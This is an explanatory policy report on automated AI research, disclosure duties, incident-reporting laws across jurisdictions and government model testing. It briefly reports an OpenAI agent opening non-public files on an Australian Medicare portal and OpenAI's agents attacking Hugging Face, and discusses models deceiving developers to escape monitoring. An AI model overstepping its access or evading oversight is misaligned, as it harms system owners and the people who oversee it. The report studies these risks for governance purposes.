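| Share of working time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI needs no time at all |
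|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.9 times | 100 times |

If the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of working time, finishing them instantly would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher. But checking its work also takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

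The right-hand column shows why relying on the share alone can be misleading. An increase of 9 percentage points from 50% to 59% raises the upper limit on speed from 2 times to 2.4 times, while the same increase from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the indicators.

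Other things can hold back progress. Experiments need chips, and training runs can take three months or more. Extra researchers, human or artificial, may duplicate each other's work or find that the easy discoveries are gone. AI also makes it easy to produce work of little value. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

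Estimates differ on how much faster staff must become to double overall progress. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding of an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that estimate and suggests that fivefold faster labour would be enough.

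In the formula above, Anthropic's estimate implies that people's work takes up about 51% of the time, and Redwood's implies about 63%. A fourfold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.9 times as fast on Redwood's, so both are consistent with the August report. Their implications for the future differ more. On Anthropic's estimate, even infinitely fast staff would only just double the pace of progress. That seems too pessimistic, since faster researchers could also find ways to use chips more efficiently.

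If AI research were fully automated, AI systems that do research could build better ones. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues describe an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether this happens depends largely on a number r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but fades if r is below 1 because discoveries get harder faster than the research workforce grows.

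The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. These are big assumptions, and the paper notes that the data are limited and the evidence on compute is mixed. To improve the estimate, researchers need data on how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI that does research, which only the companies have.

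### What companies would have to report

Charnock and colleagues wrote the most practical list of disclosures in April. It covers any model a developer uses for sensitive internal tasks, such as AI research, evaluating models or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because if the list covered only unreleased models, a company could stop reporting on a model the day it went on sale, even though staff might keep using it to build the next one.

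Developers would disclose

- how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on a few research benchmarks, and what share of internal computing they use,
- what tasks they do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews,
- what safeguards the company uses and how it has tested them,
- and who has access, which uses are forbidden, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

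The paper suggests updating the benchmark scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. METR's fastest estimate is that task lengths double every 89 days, so even this schedule would leave officials up to one doubling behind. Companies could also easily report the date staff first used a model for such tasks, which would let officials calculate how far public releases lag behind internal use.

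The September paper suggests that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, covering bottlenecks, the pace of automation, oversight of internal models and incidents. Outside bodies could also evaluate models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as US nuclear and banking regulators supervise those industries. The paper also recommends that governments find ways to slow or limit automated research if necessary, and plan for its effects before it speeds up. Its authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea of reporting has some support inside companies that would have to do it.

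IFP is more cautious about legal duties. Its August report lists five kinds of information that would help: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities needed for AI research, each company's use of automation, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. IFP wants companies to publish the first three voluntarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure of the last two and to protect whistleblowers.

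IFP supports parts of three bills. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who reveal dangers or legal violations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can speed up or automate AI research, but only those that have shown this ability "when unprompted". Read literally, that wording would exclude a model that automates research because staff told it to.

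Voluntary disclosure seems too weak for figures on the automation of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues describe as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. If every company had to disclose these figures, each would be less afraid of revealing more than its competitors do. Existing laws on frontier AI do not focus on these indicators, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "patchy, voluntary releases".

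### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. If competitors saw a company suddenly shift computing power towards internal research, they could infer that a new method works, or speed up their own automation. The usual answer is to publish summaries, delay sensitive details and give the full figures only to regulators and auditors. IFP adds that leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the general technical trends already. They may not know a rival's newest methods, though, and IFP accepts that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

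Details of safeguards are a security risk because they could help attackers or help an AI avoid detection. An auditor can examine the safeguards and publish only whether they worked. Confidential reports can leak, so governments should collect only the details they will use.

Numbers can also mislead. For example, a company could face demands for restrictions because its agents ran for many hours, even if they achieved little. Standard definitions would reduce this risk, and companies could publish their methods alongside the results. A developer may also exaggerate automation to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, so officials can't simply correct for a known bias. They need auditors who can sample tasks themselves and compare the company's claims with its computing records.

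Even good auditors may miss what a company hides. Employees might know about it, so whistleblower protection matters most where a company hasn't measured something or has kept it from the auditors. California's law already protects employees who reasonably believe their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. An employee who knows only that an internal model is far ahead of anything for sale may not meet that test. To help governments track progress as well as danger, the law would also have to protect employees who tell officials that a required report is false or incomplete.

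## Comparing what different jurisdictions require

Whether a developer has to report an AI incident depends on where it operates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring AI companies to report incidents, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. China controls AI services mainly before release. Officials compare such laws to learn what developers must tell other governments, and whether a company has to disclose less at home than abroad.

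### What makes two rules comparable

Two rules are comparable if someone can apply both to the same event and determine what each requires. Rules with similar names may cover different events. The EU requires reports of "serious incidents" and California requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and one patient dies. The death can make this a serious incident in the EU, but California's definition covers only catastrophes, security breaches and some cases of lost control, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report it there.

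A reader can compare the rules on seven points: which developers or models each rule applies to, what developers must do, which harms it covers, who receives the report, the deadline, the penalty, and what officials have done so far to enforce it. A rule can look strict on one point but be weak on another. For example, a 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't apply to events that the law doesn't count as incidents.

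| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | As in California | Generative AI services for the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Duty | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, summarise risks from internal use every quarter, report incidents | As in California, plus registration | Register the model and pass a security assessment before release |
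| Harm covered | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophes, and some security breaches and losses of control | As in California | Mainly unlawful content, discrimination and harm to individual rights; a voluntary framework adds weapons and loss of control |
| Recipient | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration of China |
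| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days, 5 days or longer, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Assessment before release; no deadline specific to frontier-AI incidents |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Set by general cybersecurity and data laws |
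| Enforcement so far | First binding information requests in August 2026 | In force since January 2026; the attorney general can seek penalties | None before January 2027 | Officials review services before release |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents but does not specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists these as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, with other deadlines for other harms. Developers that have not signed the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

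The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on *high-risk systems*, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models still apply.

Schwab and colleagues also note that certain developers now report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities. They add that the Commission lost its power to give a code of practice general validity, which would have extended it beyond the signatories. The EU's most detailed rules for frontier models therefore bind only the companies that chose to sign them.

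### The US states

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and share a definition of catastrophic risk that covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York gives developers much less time than California to report incidents, requires large developers to register, and lets its new office write further rules. The office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If the federal government sets such a standard, one report might satisfy both governments.

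New York's RAISE Act changed considerably before it was final. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 and signed the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. That version also tied reportable incidents to much larger harms than the final version does, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people. Summaries of the first version are therefore out of date on both penalties and reportable incidents.

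The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company for violating its own published framework, but that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, partly because companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks is hard to enforce when the commitments are this vague.

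Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, but the state did not yet have a reporting mandate in May. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described bills under discussion in Illinois and New York that would have required annual outside audits. Neither California nor New York adopted any independent check on what developers report, so the most important thing to look for in SB 315's final text is whether it requires audits.

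### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI apply at release. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to register their models and pass a security assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers must show that a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights, among other things. Neither California nor New York requires developers to pass a government assessment before release.

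In China, catastrophic risks from AI appear mainly in non-binding documents. The national standards committee TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It proposes grading risks by application, scale and how intelligent the system is. The committee issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to the bibliography of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

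This document is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote as a model policy for companies. That framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, but it is not a government standard.

Zhang and colleagues also write that Chinese regulations already require incident reporting, which seems to contradict the count of only three jurisdictions. The count probably leaves China out because its reporting duties come largely from general cybersecurity law and content rules rather than AI-specific laws.

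### California and the EU count different harms

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting rules would catch the incidents they are meant for. They designed an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied it to ten incidents. Five called for escalation, two called for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. They then used the difficult cases to identify four weaknesses in existing laws.

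The first problem is that most duties begin only after someone has been harmed. A developer may see a model help with a biological weapon but cannot see what the user does next. Public health rules handle this better, because countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The only similar trigger in either law is California's clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

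Both laws also judge incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but none would reach California's threshold on its own. EU financial rules avoid this problem by requiring banks to add together computer failures with the same cause.

The third weakness is in how the two laws define the harms they cover. The EU counts "serious harm to a person's health" without explaining how a developer would measure seriousness. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but so high that they exclude much serious harm.

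Finally, some harms have no starting point, so a law built around incidents has nothing to date or count. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and requiring a report when the rate rises well above it, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to agree on what to count.

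The next table applies both laws to four events. The answers are readings of the texts, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Event | Report due in the EU? | Report due in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice kills one patient | Yes | Probably not |
| Thieves copy a model's parameters, and nobody is hurt | Yes for signatories of the Code, as a cybersecurity breach | No, because the theft must lead to death or injury |
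| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, with no harm so far | Probably not | Yes, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| A data breach causes psychological harm among 10,000 users | Possibly | No, unless it passes the thresholds for a catastrophe |

Each law covers things the other doesn't, so a developer that complies with one may still break the other. A government that copies only one will miss events that the other covers.

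The study tested a procedure that its own authors had designed, and other assessors might have classified some of the ten incidents differently. Its criticism of the two laws is based on their texts, since neither law has produced a public record of reports to check it against. But most of the criticism follows directly from the wording.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, which they call AI middle powers. The study covers the EU and 19 others, including France, Germany, the UK, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya, but excludes the US and China.

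Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used language models to help extract the provisions. If a full search found nothing, the team recorded a confirmed absence, so readers can distinguish a missing rule from one the team had not looked for. An outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

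The team found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, which suggests broad agreement about what needs attention. But only 22% of provisions were in binding law, and only 42 of the documents defined general-purpose AI or something close to it. Binding laws included such a definition less often than guidance and strategies did, although definitions matter most where companies can be punished.

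| Area | What the mapping found |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation | 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law, and 2 of those 6 reach the company that built the model |
| Prohibitions | 90 of 127 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome; 56% don't say who would notice a breach |
| Incident reporting | 27 provisions, of which 19 state no consequence for failing to report |

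Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea have binding evaluation duties that apply to developers. Ten have no incident-reporting duty of their own, and only the EU has a binding duty in force for developers to report serious AI incidents.

Some countries handle AI incident reports through existing systems built for other purposes. South Korea's AI law doesn't set up a system for reporting incidents. The only duty to report them is in guidelines from the country's financial regulator, which apply to financial companies and carry no penalty. Existing systems have trained staff and familiar forms, but they still cover only the kinds of events they were designed for. A system for reporting data breaches won't record serious damage caused by an AI agent if no personal data was involved.

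As Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, the EU's top score is unsurprising because the study's framework draws heavily on EU law and OECD definitions. They also exclude near misses, so a country that requires reports of dangerous failures in which nobody was hurt could look the same as one that requires no reports.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by people at Chinese institutions, uses public information up to 31 August to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries did relatively well on setting up institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Two teams using different methods and samples therefore found the same weakness, although both assessed what governments had written down more than what they had done.

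### Models that stay inside a company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the EU, California, New York and a proposed US federal law treat models that only a company's own staff use, and identifies three gaps.

It is unclear which internally used models the laws cover. California and New York both require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The EU's AI Act mentions general-purpose models mainly when discussing their placement on the market. A recital in the Act treats building a model into a working system as placing it on the market, so an internal model is probably covered once the company does this. The boundaries remain untested.

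Second, the laws are designed for a product that stays the same between reviews, but staff may retrain an internal model every day and give it new tools. California and New York require summaries every quarter, and the EU's Code requires a new assessment after a material change. In all three places, the company decides what counts as material. It could treat each of many small changes as immaterial, even if together they transform the model.

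The third gap is that regulators cannot easily find out what exists. They may be able to demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York's register will list the companies that develop frontier models, but not the models those companies use internally. California receives summaries but not the test data behind them. In the EU, developers must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office mostly sees a general description of the company's safety procedures.

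The quarterly summaries still give California information that other governments lack. Officials could make them more useful by requiring each summary to list every model in internal use that was trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Companies would then have less discretion over what to report.

### An incident at an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

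Australia had no binding law that required OpenAI to report. Schwab and colleagues found that Australia's only reporting provision aimed at AI developers was in non-binding guidance. The answers below describe what the other laws would have required if they had applied. They are again a reading of the texts, and they assume that the model was large enough to be covered, that EU law applied as if the portal had been in a member state, and that New York's law was already in force.

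| Law | Would it have required a report? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the intrusion counts as serious | 6 August | 5 September |
| EU Code, as a breach of fundamental rights | Possibly, if the files contained personal data | 16 August | 15 September |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August, if it did | 15 September, if it did |
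| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | 4 August, if it did | 3 September, if it did |
| China's Interim Measures | Probably not, unless the agent was part of a public service | None stated | None stated |

California and New York would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and opening some files falls far short of a catastrophe. Even without an injury, however, the clause on deception would have required a report if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

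The notice of 10 September would have been too late under the five-day and 72-hour limits, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the incident. It would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of it on or after 26 August.

Each deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, so none would have helped during the weeks before OpenAI noticed. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that watches them closely. To correct this, a law could also require developers to keep records of what their agents do on outside systems and to review those records at fixed intervals.

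The Australian government might not have heard about the incident even if OpenAI had reported it on time in California. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, state officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. Reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, so Australian officials couldn't have used that law to get a copy. A duty to tell the owner of the affected system, wherever it is, would be the most useful addition for cases like this.

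### How researchers keep track of rules

Comparisons of AI rules usually start with legal databases such as AGORA, which separates AI provisions from longer laws so that users can find them. Its copies are unofficial plain text and may leave out tables and footnotes, so they are good for finding a rule but not for quoting it.

The next tool is a *concordance*, a table that matches each requirement in one document with its counterpart in another. Kwon and Casper's references to California's and New York's laws are enough to start one:

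| Requirement | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | 22757.12(a)(10) | 1421(a)(10) |
| Send regulators a quarterly summary of those risks | 22757.12(d) | 1422(b)(1) |
| Report critical safety incidents | 22757.13(c)(1), within 15 days | 1422(c)(1), within 72 hours |

This works well because New York copied much of California's text, but it is much harder where governments wrote their rules separately. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control. The United Arab Emirates' ethics documents say AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and about switches that stop a system. India wants a human to approve critical actions. The EU's Code commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A concordance could put all four in one row,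 but a company that followed one would not necessarily satisfy the others.

Even a single law can be hard to cite correctly. Gomez and colleagues quote California's clause on stolen model parameters as covering death, injury or property damage, while *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes it as covering only death or injury. The quotations may differ because the law has separate definitions for incident reports and for whistleblowers. Anyone building a comparison should record the section number and the date of the text for every entry.

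Databases of legal texts also contain little information about enforcement. AGORA's entry for the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up by April 2026, gives that deadline but not whether the Pentagon met it. Similarly, a database that stores only laws would not show that the EU issued its first binding information requests in August 2026, the same month it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Such a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, so trackers should record requests, formal findings and fines separately.

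Trackers can also miss voluntary standards that companies treat as mandatory in practice. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In China, a recommended standard from April 2025 gives concrete criteria for the assessments that providers must pass before release. A company could in theory ignore the standard, but it would then have to convince officials another way. A database that labels the Japanese guidance and the Chinese standard "non-binding" would be legally correct but would mislead a foreign government about how companies behave.

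Translation causes further errors. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. It appears in the Chinese names of both the AI Safety Governance Framework and the committee that wrote it, but the committee's English name translates it as "cybersecurity". An English reader may think a document concerns only accidents when it also concerns hackers or state security. Schwab and colleagues had no fluent reader for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they used AI translation, translated the results back to check them, and asked experts to settle differences. A government should have a lawyer read the original text of any provision on which a decision depends.

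### The argument that rivals will not hold back

Comparisons of rules often serve an argument against having them: a country shouldn't restrain its AI developers, because its rivals won't restrain theirs. The argument needs four premises:

1. The proposed rule would substantially slow developers at home.
2. Rival countries will not impose a similar burden on their own developers.
3. The rivals are close enough to catch up or pull ahead as a result.
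4. Losing that ground would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Scott Kupor, a US official, made a version of this argument in October 2026. He is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up that month to coordinate AI policy. MeriTalk reports that he argued against broadly slowing AI development because other countries would carry on, saying, "There is no magical kill switch somewhere". But he accepted other kinds of oversight. He said that companies must test products before release and tell the government when problems arise, and that officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work.

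Most of the duties compared here, such as writing a quarterly summary or reporting an incident, would not noticeably delay the next model of a company that can afford a frontier training run. A pause, or a long approval process before each release, is much more likely to cause a noticeable delay.

Chinese developers face some restraint, since China already makes providers of public AI services pass an assessment before release. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also promised to assess models for safety before making them public. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and that year's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

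But China's binding assessments mostly cover content, and its documents on catastrophic risk are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that China did not require them at the time. The Interim Measures apply to public services, so a Chinese company could probably use a powerful model internally without the release assessment. The premise is therefore wrong about releases but closer to the truth about developing dangerous capabilities.

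A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, which has no binding federal law on frontier models. A senior member of the US government's AI task force has also publicly rejected slowing down. If both governments reason this way, each one's refusal to slow down gives the other evidence for the second premise, even if both would prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement could change this, but only if each side could check what the other was doing.

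The third premise depends on how large the gap between the countries is. The fourth compares losing ground to rivals with the harm a rule prevents, and some of that harm doesn't depend on rivals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and would have done the same damage if China had no AI industry. A rule that prevents such incidents protects the country that adopts it, whatever other countries do.

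A country's rules can also reach foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a covered model on the EU market, including Chinese companies. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much this achieves. Some researchers expect companies to take the cheap option of writing detailed documents for Europe and disclosing less when they sell the same model elsewhere. Others point out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would be expensive. If they are right, European rules could make models safer in countries that have no such rules.

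### A pause that depends on competitors

Companies use the same reasoning about each other. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

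A reasonable argument for the change is that if a cautious company stops while an equally advanced but less careful one continues, the world may gain little safety and lose some influence over how the technology develops. However, if two companies at the same level both have this policy, neither will pause, even if both lack adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

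The policy also depends on Anthropic knowing its lead, which it can't easily judge because it has to compare its best model with its competitors' best models, including those they have not released. If it overestimates a rival, it will keep going when the policy calls for a pause, and if it underestimates one, it may pause while behind, which the change was meant to prevent. A company under commercial pressure is more likely to overestimate its rivals.

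Anthropic could make the commitment easier to check by saying in advance how many months count as a significant lead and which tests it would use to measure that lead. It could then ask an outside body to judge whether it has such a lead. A government centre that tests several companies' unreleased models could judge this better than any of the companies, provided it could tell one company about its lead without revealing what the others had built.

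## Government testing before release

CAISI and AISI, the US and British testing centres, need a developer's consent to test its models. Neither centre has the legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

### What a tester needs

Testers need to get the model a few weeks before launch, while the company can still repair a safeguard or hold back a dangerous function. By the day before launch, the company has already promised the model to customers and will be reluctant to change it.

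Testers also need a version with reduced safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities, and a thief who copied its parameters could probably remove the refusals. They should also have the finished version, since only that one shows how well the safeguards work.

Testing takes time and a lot of computing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, which covers only one kind of ability. In August, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used the most AI computing each used more than $7,000 worth a day, at customer prices. At that rate, a government evaluator working 250 days a year would use about $1.75 million of computing. CAISI's basic budget of $10 million would cover the computing for fewer than six such evaluators, even if none of it went to salaries. Developers can provide the computing free, but then each company decides how thoroughly its own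 model is tested.

Some tests need staff with security clearance. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, an evaluator may have to compare it with classified designs.

Finally, someone has to be required to act on the result. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected in May to a planned federal review that would not necessarily block any model, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That's fair, but such a review can still help the government monitor models. If it learns that a model can break into hospital networks, it can warn the hospitals, even if it can't delay the model.

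### One evaluation, from offer to report

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit its current policies (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Under these agreements, the developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff test it, on classified systems if necessary, and can bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can test the model again after release and give the developer feedback.

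CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May, so the arrangement works at some scale. The count doesn't indicate how many different models the centre tested, how long it had with each, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. It may also include foreign models such as China's DeepSeek, which CAISI can test without the developer's permission.

In the case of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, government testing seems to have had little influence on the decisions that followed. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the US government used export controls to force it offline. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but it came out of a struggle between people with access to President Trump. Fall held technical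 meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but the pressure on the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access came from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that June, so outsiders can't tell whether the results supported the block, the reopening or neither. More is public about the British tests of the same models. Anthropic's system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI.

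### The order of 2 June and its framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the classified cyber benchmarking, also gave the government a second way to see models early. Once the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model as a "covered frontier model", its developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

Thirty days is enough for a careful test of cyber capabilities, but it leaves little time to repair a serious fault and test the model again. The NSA is a sensible choice to judge cyberattacks because its cleared staff know which attacks matter. But its secrecy means outsiders can't check whether it treats rival companies' models alike.

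A voluntary framework was supposed to fill in the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official did not describe its contents, and the White House had still not published it in September.

The order's refusal to authorise mandatory licensing also fits poorly with the government's actions. Besides blocking Mythos and Fable, the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that expects trouble if it releases a model without approval already faces something close to a licensing requirement,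 but without published criteria, a deadline or a clear way to appeal.

### What happened to the US centre

CAISI went through a turbulent year:

- In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked.
- In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.
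- In June, the administration halted the centre's published assessments. Members of Congress began asking why in August.
- Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director.
- In autumn, the centre became CAISSI, in line with an order of 29 September that told the executive branch to use Trump's term "super intelligence".
- By early November, officials had asked its staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) attributes this to two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

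The centre still tests models, and it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But it has lost most of its value to anyone outside the government. Officials may have good reasons to hide how a model carried out an attack, but they could publish the results without those details.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. An administration can therefore reshape it without a new law. The House draft that FedScoop describes would have put the centre into law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also give it a legal basis but only $20 million, because House rules prevented the committee from going higher. That bill also calls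 for a study of moving the centre out of NIST.

Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the centre to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Unless companies were required to share their data, the centre would have to rely on what they volunteered.

### The British counterpart

Estimates of the funding gap between the US centre and Britain's AISI depend on what they count. The US centre's budget is one-eighth of AISI's if only the $10 million a year from Congress is included. Adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund brings the US figure for 2026 to $15 million, and AISI has almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

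| | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million in 2026 with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Legal powers | None over developers | No direct regulatory powers |
| Links within government | Part of NIST, with informal reporting to the White House | Advises on regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre; its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister |
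| Publication | No assessments since June 2026 | Test results and estimates of trends |
| Findings credited in the model documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

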